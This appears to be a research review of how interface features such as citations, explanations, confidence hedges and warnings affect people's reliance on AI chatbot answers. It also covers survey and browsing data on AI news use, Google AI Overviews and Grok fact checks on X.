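A chatbot can give the same verdict with or without links, reasons, a statement of confidence or a friendly tone, and each of these can change how much people rely on it. A feature that makes people rely more on right and wrong answers alike helps only if the system is more accurate than its users. A better feature would make people more selective by raising *a* (the rate at which they follow right verdicts) relative to *b* (the rate at which they follow wrong ones). Experiments suggest that people become more selective mainly when something leads them to evidence that can contradict the answer. Features that only make an answer look more or less reliable mostly raise or lower trust in all the system's answers, whether right or wrong.

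### Links and citations

The largest experiment on links is *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), with 4,927 US participants in spring 2024. They read nine answers from Google's AI search on topics such as gun control and vaccines, and rated each from 1 to 7 for accuracy, believability, completeness, trustworthiness and lack of bias. The measure of trust was the average of these five ratings. Everyone saw the same text, but some also saw links to sources.

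Links raised trust by 0.09 points, or 1.5% of the scale's range. Trust was about the same whether the links were all valid or included a bad one, and Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust even when a model has invented them. But they tested this by replacing only one link in each altered answer, usually with a broken link and sometimes with a working link to an irrelevant page. Adding links also produced only about one extra click for every three answers, so most readers had no chance to discover the bad one.

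More worryingly, links also raised trust in an answer that Google itself had got wrong. Asked how governments fight inflation, Google recommended higher spending and lower taxes, which are measures against deflation. One of the links pointed to the error, since it led to an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation".

Li and Aral also told some participants what percentage of users had supposedly found an answer helpful, using randomly chosen numbers. Low percentages (5% to 35%) produced ratings 0.21 points lower than high ones (65% to 95%), more than twice the effect of links. Because the percentages were unrelated to whether an answer was right, they can only have changed how much participants trusted answers in general.

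Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a small number that showed a web address when the reader hovered over it. For some participants, the addresses came from other people's questions and were unrelated to the answer.

People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations worked no better than one. The researchers report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. About 42% of the people who received citations checked at least one. But readers looked at the address for only about 10% of the answers that had citations, so they usually could not have known whether the source was relevant. The lower ratings for random citations may have come from people who found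 one irrelevant source and then trusted later answers less.

People reported less trust in answers whose citations they had checked. This is a correlation, which Ding and colleagues expected because people who doubt an answer have more reason to check it. When people checked random citations, their trust averaged 7.55 out of 10, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Checking may therefore remove the trust added by a random citation, but people checked citations for only 193 answers, including those with relevant citations.

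### Sources and explanations compared

Neither experiment deliberately varied whether the answers were right, so neither can separate *a* from *b*. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) varied correctness in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Their 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no questions about obscure facts with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. They saw Theta's answer either alone or with a one-paragraph explanation, links to three sources, or both.

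The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last two columns are calculations of how often people would be right overall if the AI were right on 50% or 90% of questions. The 90% column assumes people would react the same way to a more accurate system.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | People's accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | People's accuracy, AI right 90% of the time |
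|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible. Agreement includes cases where people would have given that answer anyway, so the differences between rows are a better measure of reliance than the percentages themselves.

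Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and, if anything, slightly raised agreement with right ones. By the same calculation, sources alone do better than an explanation alone if the AI is right less than about 75% of the time, and worse above that. Whether a designer should remove explanations therefore depends on how often the AI is right, even though explanations increase over-reliance.

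Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the answer was wrong, they wanted to ask one 65% of the time if it came without an explanation and 28% of the time if it came with one. In a real conversation, a follow-up question might have exposed the mistake.

The sources helped partly because they were real, relevant and mostly accurate even when Theta's answer was wrong, so a reader who opened one could often find the right answer. Participants clicked on a source for 22% to 28% of the answers that included sources, and 45 wrote that they had departed from Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it. If a fact-checking chatbot makes an error because it retrieved a false page, it will cite that page, and a reader who follows the link will find the same error there. The 10-point improvement is therefore closer to a best case.

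Some of the wrong explanations contained contradictions. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers with contradictions than on other wrong answers. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations had one, and the researchers had not added them deliberately, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. If newer models contradict themselves less often, users will have this warning sign less often when an answer is wrong.

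### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

When a language model picks an answer in a multiple-choice test, it also assigns that answer a probability, which researchers call the model's confidence. This probability gives some information about whether the answer is likely to be right, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the model's confidence with users' estimates of how likely each answer was to be right.

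Confidence can go wrong in two ways. *Calibration* is how well the level of confidence matches the actual share of right answers. To measure it, researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence and average the mismatch:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share right|)

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

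Suppose a chatbot gives ten verdicts and six are right. The table sorts the ten verdicts first by the model's confidence and then by a reader's.

| Group | Verdicts | Right | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model more confident | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Model less confident | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Reader more confident | 5 | 3 | 90% |
| Reader less confident | 5 | 3 | 80% |

The model's calibration error is zero because its confidence matches its accuracy in both groups. The reader is 30 points too confident in one group and 20 in the other, for an average error of 25 points. The *calibration gap* between reader and model is therefore 25 points.

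There are 6 × 4 = 24 ways to pair a right verdict with a wrong one. The model was more confident in the right verdict in 12 pairs, equally confident in 10 and less confident in 2. Counting each tie as half, its discrimination is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. The reader was more confident in the right verdict in 6 pairs, equally confident in 12 and less confident in 6, which gives 0.50. The *discrimination gap* is about 0.21.

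If a warning makes this reader 25 points less confident in every verdict, their calibration error falls from 25 points to 5. Their discrimination stays at 0.50, which means they still can't tell which verdicts to reject. Because selectivity in the simple model depends on discrimination, a general warning can remove most of the calibration error without making anyone more selective.

In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on discrimination, a measure of how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. They also tended to overestimate how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions.

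The longer the explanation, the more confident people were, but they got no better at judging whether the answer was right. In one set of multiple-choice questions, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Across all the questions, there was no real difference in discrimination between the long explanations (0.54) and the third version (0.57).

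### Putting doubt into words

People respond to stated confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 68% for "I would answer it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". Small changes in wording also mattered. The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's". These figures are all multiples of 4%, so each may be based on only about 25 responses.

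Such sensitivity is useful only if the wording reflects the chance that the answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues had models write explanations in a low-, medium- or high-confidence style, regardless of the model's actual confidence, then analysed only the cases in which the two matched. People's confidence was better calibrated in those cases and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, which narrowed both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap.

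Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the answer they rejected would have been right 39% of the time. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge that the questions required, so knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help them much.

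In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resource, including an internet search. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were right on four questions and wrong on four. For some participants, half of these answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For others, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

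| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges reduced agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges also reduced agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. Because the AI was right exactly half the time, combining the two columns gives estimates of *a* and *b* for all answers, including those people would have given anyway. Without hedges, people agreed with roughly 95% of right answers and 67% of wrong ones. With first-person hedges, they agreed with about 98% and 52%. These figures are approximate because the published percentages are estimates from a statistical model. In their own analysis, the researchers also attribute the gain in accuracy to people following fewer wrong answers.

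The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge was as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one. But people were more likely to search the internet when an answer contained a first-person hedge (34% of the time, against 23%), and a search would tend to confirm a right answer and expose a wrong one. Even an uninformative hedge can therefore make people more selective about which answers they accept, if they are able and willing to check.

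The benefit apparently spread to answers without hedges. People in the first-person group were right on about 74% of these, compared with 64% in the group that never saw a hedge. This is the opposite of the implied truth effect and is encouraging for fact-checking, but people answering medical questions for a study may be more careful than people scrolling through a feed.

People without the AI were right 74% of the time, slightly more often than those who saw its answers with first-person hedges. This is expected, since the AI was right only half the time. First-person hedges also lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, while impersonal hedges did not lower it. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot therefore has a reason to avoid first-person hedges, even though they worked best.

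### Highlighting doubtful statements

A verdict often rests on several statements, some better supported than others. Unlike a hedge at the start of an answer, coloured highlighting can show readers which statements to doubt. Li and Aral highlighted statements with good references in green and those with conflicting evidence online in orange. They chose the colours by hand, so they tested what a careful checker might display, not a model's own confidence.

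Highlighting lowered trust in the whole answer by 0.16 points on average. Most of this drop seems to have come from answers with only orange highlighting, which scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, orange-only highlighting lowered trust by about a third of a point and highlighting in both colours lowered it hardly at all. The paper describes both versions as reducing trust, but these averages suggest that green highlighting largely offset the effect of the orange.

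The experiment can't show whether readers doubted the orange statements and kept believing the rest, because participants rated each answer as a whole. Highlighting may have made them read less critically, since they spent about five seconds less on each answer. A reader who treats the colours as a finished fact check has less reason to examine the text, and will judge it badly whenever the colours are wrong.

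### Evidence next to the verdict

Warren and colleagues showed 208 people eight claims, taken mostly from professional fact-checking sites. Each claim came with an AI system's verdict, a percentage for its certainty and two documents. The documents opened on the same screen, so participants didn't have to leave the page as they would with links. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third saw neither. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

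Participants were fairly selective, using the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Only three people never opened a document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Whether the AI was right or wrong, people most often said they had based their decisions on the evidence. They named the explanation in 56% of decisions when the verdict was right and 48% when it was wrong. Some wrote that they had noticed an error because the explanation didn't match the evidence.

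Neither type of explanation changed how often people followed right or wrong verdicts, whereas in the experiment with Theta, explanations increased reliance on both. The likely reason is that the evidence was so easy to read, and that the explanations quoted or summarised it. But people checked less when they had an explanation. In the groups with explanations, 55% and 57% opened every document, compared with 83% in the group without one. Skipping documents might have led to more errors if the documents had been longer or the explanations more persuasive.

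The certainty percentage influenced people even though it did not indicate whether a verdict was right. The researchers had arranged for right and wrong verdicts to appear equally often with high and low certainty, yet people used the verdict 63% of the time when certainty was high and 47% when it was low. They also tended to believe evidence that contained statistics, although the researchers had removed the names of the sources.

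All the groups had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents reduced over-reliance. The researchers also told participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable, so they didn't have to judge its reliability, which is a large part of real fact-checking. "Do more research" was also an easy choice because participants didn't have to do the research. Outside an experiment, a person who declines to use a verdict may keep their first belief.

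People who reported more trust in the system tended to follow its verdicts more and use the evidence less. Both are correlations, but together they are concerning because the people most likely to accept a wrong verdict may also be the least likely to read the document that contradicts it.

### Making people decide first

*Cognitive forcing* designs make people think about a question before they can accept a machine's answer. In the version that Warren and colleagues describe, people see the same information as the AI and must make their own prediction before its output appears. Such designs can reduce over-reliance, according to the title of a 2021 paper by Zana Buçinca and colleagues that Warren and colleagues cite.

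Two of the conversation experiments used this order, although neither set out to test it. He and colleagues had people rate each headline before discussing it with a chatbot, and Rani and colleagues had people judge each picture first. In the first of He and colleagues' experiments, people still changed their ratings nearly as much after wrong verdicts as after right ones, so committing to a judgement first doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice. It may have helped somewhat, but no comparison group saw the verdict first.

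The main risk is that people defend the judgement they have already made. The datasets that Berger and colleagues combined offer indirect evidence of this. People who weighed an AI's advice against their own judgement were more selective than independent judges who settled the same kind of disagreement (*a*/*b* was about 1.7 against 1.3), but they rejected so much good advice that their accuracy improved less. Given how often right and wrong advice contradicted people in those datasets, the two groups' adoption rates imply accuracy gains of about 4.5 points for people judging against their own answer and 8 for the independent judges.

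In the simple model, forcing people to decide first suits an unreliable checker much better than a good one. For a person who is right 70% of the time and a checker that is right 85% of the time, the change in accuracy is 0.255*a* − 0.105*b*. For each point that a forced first judgement takes off *a*, it must therefore take at least 2.4 points off *b* to be worthwhile. If the checker is right only 60% of the time, a reduction of about 0.64 points in *b* is enough.

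Making a first judgement unaided also takes time and effort, and people may be using a chatbot to save both. With breaking news, they may be able to judge only by how plausible the story sounds. Someone who had to decide unaided whether US forces had captured Maduro might well have said no, and would then have found ChatGPT's mistaken denial easier to believe.

A related approach, called evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against each possibility and lets the reader decide. Si and colleagues tested similar two-sided explanations, which worked no better than search results.

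### Conversational tone and verification buttons

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar had 477 people ask a question of what they were told was a new AI health assistant. The chatbot gave false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the chatbot answered in a highly conversational style.

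Liao and Sundar explain this with the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines lack human judgement. A chatbot that talks like a person is less likely to bring that belief to mind, so users have one less reason to be cautious. They may still hold the positive heuristic, that machines are more objective than people. A conversational chatbot could then seem to understand the question as a person would and still be impartial.

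The researchers also tested ways to encourage people to check the information. Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. Clicking it was optional for some and required for others to continue. The icon alone did not lower trust. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of the participants verified the information when they had the option.

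People who chose to click may already have been more sceptical, which may partly explain the difference between them and the others. The compulsory button avoids this problem, but the university's account doesn't report the results for that button separately. The chatbot was also always wrong, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. Researchers would need to repeat the test with right answers as well to find out whether a conversational tone or a button affects selectivity. A button that confirmed right answers and exposed wrong ones would raise *a* and lower *b*, but it would need a checker more reliable than the chatbot.

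### Warnings that a chatbot is biased

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested a warning on a chatbot meant mostly to give people accurate information. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control works as its supporters hope. Each person discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT over three rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

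Before the conversation, one group saw no message and another read a general note that AI can be biased and that companies try to correct this. The remaining two groups read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing political side. The stronger version of this message included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Democrats saw him with Donald Trump, and Republicans saw him with Nancy Pelosi.

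| Message before the conversation | Change in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | −1.20 |
| Biased against your party, mild version | −0.93 |
| Biased against your party, strong version | −0.86 |

The strong version reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely abandoned their belief fell from 34% to 22%. Both versions also reduced persuasion compared with the general note, so the effect depended on the claim that the chatbot favoured the other side. The effects on Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly.

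People who read the strong warning wrote more to the chatbot and argued back more. They were also persuaded less, even though the conversation let them raise objections and get answers. A warning of bias may lead people to look for faults in an argument they would otherwise have considered on its merits.

An explicit accusation of bias seems to matter more than a slant that people notice for themselves, which had little effect in He and colleagues' experiments. People already hear such accusations from politicians and business leaders. DiGiuseppe and Robison mention Trump's complaints about "woke" AI and similar ones from Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok.

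The experiment had no group in which the chatbot argued for something false, so it can't show whether the warning would have reduced the effect of false arguments as much. If the warning lowered both *a* and *b* by 28%, any gain or loss in the simple model would shrink by 28%. The indiscriminate person who gained 9 points with a good checker would gain 6.5, and the person who lost 6 points with a poor one would lose 4.3.

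General warnings therefore make most sense when a system is less accurate than its users, but the people who issue them often don't know whether it is. A more specific warning, such as that a chatbot often fails on news from the past day or on altered photographs, would give readers some basis for deciding which answers to check, but none of these experiments tested one.

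## Surveys and browsing records

In the experiments so far, researchers showed people an AI's answer and recorded their reactions. In ordinary life, people choose whether to ask a chatbot, and search engines often show them an AI answer they did not ask for. Surveys suggest that only a small minority get news from chatbots each week, but that most people see AI summaries when they search. Browsing records show that these summaries lead people to open fewer web pages, but not whether those people end up believing anything false.

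### How many people get news from AI

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,166 US adults from 24 to 30 August 2026 and asked how often they get news from "AI chatbots like ChatGPT or Gemini". *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 3% said often, 12% sometimes, 20% rarely and 65% never. The share who get news from chatbots at least sometimes was therefore 15%, up from 9% a year earlier. Including those who rarely do raises it to 35%. Only 1% said they preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news.

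The widest survey is the *Digital News Report* (2026), which covers almost 100,000 people in 48 markets and is published by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10%. According to Press Gazette, the survey found no rise in Britain or the United States, which seems to contradict Pew. But Pew ran its survey after the Reuters Institute published its report in June, and it counted people who get news this way "sometimes", who may not do so every week.

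These figures do not count people who use AI to check claims. The closest figure comes from the Reuters Institute, which asked people who use chatbots for news what they do with them. A third said they ask how reliable a news source is, or only about 3% of all respondents. This use ranked high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low, and in Hungary and Romania, where few people trust the news. Elections don't seem to bring many more people to chatbots. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of US adults had asked chatbots for election information by October.

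Search engines reach far more people. Seven in ten Americans get news from them at least sometimes, often to learn more about a story or check whether it is true (Reed, 2026, *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*). Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 59% see these summaries often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. People may therefore never have requested most of the AI fact checks they see. But according to the Reuters Institute, Google switches off its AI Overviews for some news searches, particularly on breaking stories, so a search about the morning's news may return only articles.

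### What people say they trust

Figures from surveys of trust in AI range from under a fifth to three-quarters, depending on who answers and what the question is about. Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search* describes a 2026 survey by the polling company YouGov in 19 markets, and its US trust figures cover people who search online. Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025), in *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) extended that survey to nine countries, and Simon, one of its researchers, sets out the trust results in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026). The Pew figure in the table comes from Plainspoke (2026), a newsletter that summarised the August survey.

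| Who answered | What the question was about | Share who trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, Digital News Report | News from AI chatbots | 20% |
| Non-users, Digital News Report | News from AI chatbots | 17% |
| Users, Digital News Report | News from AI chatbots | 44% |
| US online searchers, YouGov | Information from an AI assistant | 28% |
| People who had seen AI search answers, six countries (2025) | Those answers | 50% |
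| US adults who had seen AI summaries, Pew | Information in the summaries | 58% ("at least some" trust) |
| People who used AI for news, nine countries (2026) | The answers | 72% |
| People who used AI for factual questions, nine countries (2026) | The answers | 75% |

The 20% in the first row mostly reflects the opinions of people who don't use chatbots for news. If a tenth of respondents are users, the weighted average is 0.1 × 44 + 0.9 × 17, or 19.7%. The finding that only one person in five trusts AI news is therefore weak evidence of how people treat the answers they receive.

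The 44% and the 72% both describe people who use AI for news, so the gap needs a different explanation. One question was about news from chatbots in general, and the other was about answers that people had used. Someone may well think chatbots are unreliable on the whole but the answers they get themselves are fine. The two surveys also covered different countries at different times, which could account for part of the gap. Pew's measure of trust was less strict than the others, since a person with "some" trust might have chosen a neutral answer in another survey.

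None of these questions measures whether people's trust matches how accurate chatbots are. In Pew's survey, 57% of people who ever get news from chatbots said they at least sometimes come across information they think is inaccurate. That isn't an error rate, because people can miss mistakes and can take surprising truths for mistakes. Plainspoke reports that 29% of this group find it easy to tell what is true in chatbot news, 36% find it difficult and 34% don't know.

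People who understand AI better seem to trust it slightly less. fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), an online summary of the nine-country report, describes a test of AI knowledge with 52 true-or-false statements. Among people equally aware of AI tools, those with higher scores reported slightly lower use and trust, mainly because they knew more about AI's limitations. This could be healthy caution, but general doubt doesn't help people identify which answers are wrong.

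### Differences by country, age and politics

Of the 19 markets in YouGov's survey, the United States had the lowest rate of AI-assisted search, at 48%, compared with 54% in Britain and 89% in India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. Search Engine Journal also says Millennials lead other American generations in using AI assistants for search, at 33%. The national rate can't be higher than the leading generation's, so the 48% must come from a broader question than the 33%.

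Some differences between countries reflect what companies offer more than what people want. In the 2025 survey by Simon and colleagues, 70% of people in Argentina had seen an AI search answer in the past week, but only 29% had in France, where Google had not launched AI Overviews. In the Digital News Report, more people used chatbots for news in markets where trust in them was higher, and this relationship was stronger for chatbots than for social media. Trust may lead people to use chatbots, but using them may also increase trust.

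Younger people report much more contact with AI than older people. In the Digital News Report, 17% of the youngest group used chatbots for news each week, compared with 5% of the oldest. Pew found that 76% of Americans under 30 often see AI summaries, compared with 33% of those aged 65 and over.

Politics seems to matter less. Weekly use for news was 16% among people who called themselves very left-wing and 15% among those who called themselves very right-wing, well above the 10% average. The Reuters Institute attributes this partly to interest in news, which is higher at both extremes. Pew found no major difference between the parties in how useful Americans find AI summaries, according to Inland News Today's *Americans increasingly say they see AI summaries in search results* (2026), a reprint of Eddy's article.

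### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, so records of what they click are better evidence of behaviour. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, uses Pew's browsing data for March 2025 and reports that people clicked less when Google showed an AI summary. But Google may show summaries mainly for simple questions that need no click, in which case people would have clicked less anyway.

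*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) solved this problem by removing the summaries for a randomly chosen group of users. The researchers recruited Americans in January 2026 who mainly used Google and Chrome on a desktop computer, and 1,065 took part after installing a browser extension. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 of them. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview before it appeared and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, whenever they searched.

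Over two weeks the first two groups made 70,132 searches, and about 42% of these triggered an overview. In the second group the extension recorded when an overview would have appeared, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search with and without one. They counted unpaid clicks to outside websites from anywhere on the page.

| Type of search | Measure | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
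|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered an overview | Clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Triggered an overview | Searches with no click | 72% | 54% |
| Did not trigger one | Clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Did not trigger one | Searches with no click | 50% | 47% |

Overviews therefore cut clicks by about 38%. The last two rows serve as a check on the method. The extension changed nothing on those pages, and the small differences there were not statistically significant. The two groups also searched about equally often. Over the two weeks, people who saw overviews averaged about 16 clicks from the affected searches, and hiding the overviews raised the average to between 23 and 24.

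The effect of hiding the overview seems to have depended on its position on the page. Hiding it raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search when it was at the top, as it was in more than 80% of cases, but made no difference when it appeared lower down. However, Google chose the position, so the searches in the two cases may have differed in other ways.

The results also suggest that simpler comparisons like Pew's are roughly accurate. Among people who saw Google as usual, searches with an overview averaged 0.38 clicks, 40% fewer than the 0.63 for searches without one. That is close to the 38% from the experiment, so the kind of question people asked explains little of the difference in this sample.

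Removing the overviews did not change people's satisfaction. Both groups gave about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, information quality and ease of finding information. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take visitors from publishers without measurably improving the user's experience. That may be too strong, since a satisfaction score wouldn't necessarily show whether overviews saved people time or helped them learn more. People also may not have missed the overviews because they didn't notice they were gone. More than 95% of both groups either had not noticed any change to the page or were unsure.

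AI Mode was less popular. Many participants removed the extension or found ways around it, and those who stayed rated their searches at around 3 out of 5. They clicked an average of 0.36 outside links per session, even though one session could contain several questions. Because many people dropped out, the researchers treat this group's results as exploratory.

### What fewer clicks mean for checking

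In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links reduced over-reliance partly because some people opened them and found that the answer was wrong. Overviews make people less likely to open links. With an overview on the page, people clicked through to a website in 28% of searches, compared with 46% when the extension hid it.

Suppose people make 1,000 searches about doubtful claims, Google shows an overview each time, and 100 of the overviews are wrong. Suppose also that people click equally often whether the overview is right or wrong. Then 72 people see a wrong overview and open nothing. Without the overview, about 18 of them would have opened a page, which might have given them the right answer. The other 54 would still have opened nothing, but they would have seen only headlines and short extracts instead of a complete wrong answer.

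On the same assumptions, 648 people see a correct overview and open nothing, and about 162 of them would have opened a page without it. Readers who don't click can therefore be correctly informed, and most of those who see an accurate overview will be. Some will also have avoided a misleading page. In NPR's test, ordinary search results sometimes repeated propaganda, and whether the AI summary was better depended on the search engine.

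Clicking is also a rough measure of checking. In the Digital News Report, the most common reason people gave for clicking through to a news source was to get more detail, cited by 59% of those who clicked from search engines and 51% from chatbots. Chatbot users were more likely than search engine users to say they wanted to verify the news or find out about the source. People can also check without clicking, for example by comparing the overview with the headlines below it.

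Agarwal and Sen did not measure what participants believed or whether the overviews were right. Their preliminary draft does not yet separate news from other searches, and people may click more when looking up a disputed claim than when looking up a recipe. The experiment also left out phones, where an overview can fill most of the screen.

### Low trust and heavy use

Only a fifth of people in the Digital News Report trust news from chatbots, yet 51% of people in the six countries that the Reuters Institute has surveyed since 2024 now use AI every week. Much of this difference arises because the trust figure mostly reflects the opinions of non-users, and most weekly use is unrelated to news. In the same six countries, 9% use AI for news.

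People also use AI for reasons other than trust. In the nine-country survey, 64% said they use it because it gives faster and easier answers, and 56% because they can talk to it in ordinary language. Only 21% said it gives them more reliable information than other sources. This is compatible with the 72% to 75% who trust the answers, because a person can think a chatbot is right often enough without thinking it more reliable than a newspaper.

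The two Reuters Institute reports appear to disagree about how much trust matters. The Digital News Report says trust plays an important part in whether people use chatbots for news, while Simon says it does not seem central to why people rely on AI. Both could be true if people need a minimum of trust before they will use a chatbot, and how much they then use it depends on convenience.

Some people may use AI heavily but rely on it only in part. Among people in YouGov's survey who use AI assistants to search, 16% start with them, 32% use them after trying other sources and 27% use them only for particular questions. AI Overviews require even less trust, because people see them without choosing to. Few participants in Agarwal and Sen's experiment noticed when the overviews disappeared, so having read them before is little evidence that participants trusted them.

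Low stated trust does not guarantee that people will be careful. The students in Skitka's study underestimated how reliable their aid was but still followed many of its wrong instructions. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is unreliable may likewise read an AI overview, find it plausible and not check it.

### Whether people who trust AI check it less

Some self-reports hint that people who trust AI answers more also check them more. In the 2025 survey by Simon and colleagues, younger adults expressed slightly more trust in AI search answers and were also more likely to say they click the links in them. Of everyone who had seen such answers, 33% said they always or often click through, 37% sometimes and 28% rarely or never. YouGov found a similar pattern for frequency of use, with 33% of frequent users saying that what they most often do after an AI answer is click the links, compared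 with 22% of all AI searchers. Search Engine Journal takes this to mean that the people who use AI most are also the most likely to verify its answers.

These patterns don't show that trust makes people check more. A difference between age groups may not hold for individuals, so the young adults who trust AI answers may not be the ones who click. Checking may also come first, with people trusting AI and using it more after they click and find that the sources support the answer. Since clicking sounds responsible, people who like AI may exaggerate how often they do it.

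Click-through figures also vary greatly depending on who is counted. In the Digital News Report, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through to news sources from chatbots. Only 9% of respondents in the countries concerned used chatbots for news, so the share among users is around two-fifths.

Agarwal and Sen's records suggest the opposite of the self-reports. Before the experiment, participants rated their trust in AI-generated information from 1 to 5. When overviews were visible, people who had answered 4 or 5 made about 0.10 fewer clicks per search than the others. When overviews were hidden, the difference was 0.02, but the change in this difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant.

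The pattern was clearer for people who felt comfortable using AI tools. They made 0.14 fewer clicks per search than others when overviews were visible but only 0.01 fewer when the overviews were hidden, and the difference between these gaps was significant. They therefore seem to click less when an AI answer is available rather than in general, as one would expect if they were relying on it.

These records are better evidence than people's memories, but they don't prove that trust reduces checking. Agarwal and Sen randomly assigned the overviews but not people's levels of trust, so people with high and low trust may have differed in other ways, such as the questions they asked. Agarwal and Sen also asked about trust in AI information in general, while Simon and colleagues asked about trust in AI search answers.

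Trust in the cited source may also matter. AOP's *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (2026) reports that the more people trust a source, the more likely they are to accept an AI answer without clicking. AOP represents British publishers, who lose money when people don't click, so it has an interest in this result. Researchers could test whether trust itself changes behaviour by using an extension like Agarwal and Sen's to show randomly chosen people a truthful notice of how accurate the overviews are. They could then record how often participants open the sources behind correct and incorrect overviews.

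## Chatbots that check claims in public on X

On X, anyone can call a chatbot into a public thread, where others can read the question and the answer, whereas Google shows an AI Overview to one searcher at a time. Researchers can therefore count the requests on X and compare the answers with human judgements. In 2025, people asked for more than 1.5 million of these fact checks in English alone. The bots' verdicts matched a professional fact-checker's a little over half the time. This rate is better than it sounds, but answers about war footage could change from one minute to the next.

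### Calling a bot into a thread

A user replies to a post, tags @grok and asks something like "is this true?" Grok then posts its answer in the thread. Perplexity's account works the same way. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found a median wait of 2.7 minutes for Grok's answer in spring 2025. By early 2026 the median was 59 seconds, according to Wack and Warren.

Nobody reviews a chatbot's answer before it appears, whether on X or in a private chat. A mistake in a private chat reaches only the person who asked, but on X it also reaches the author of the post and anyone else reading the thread, who may repeat it or argue with it.

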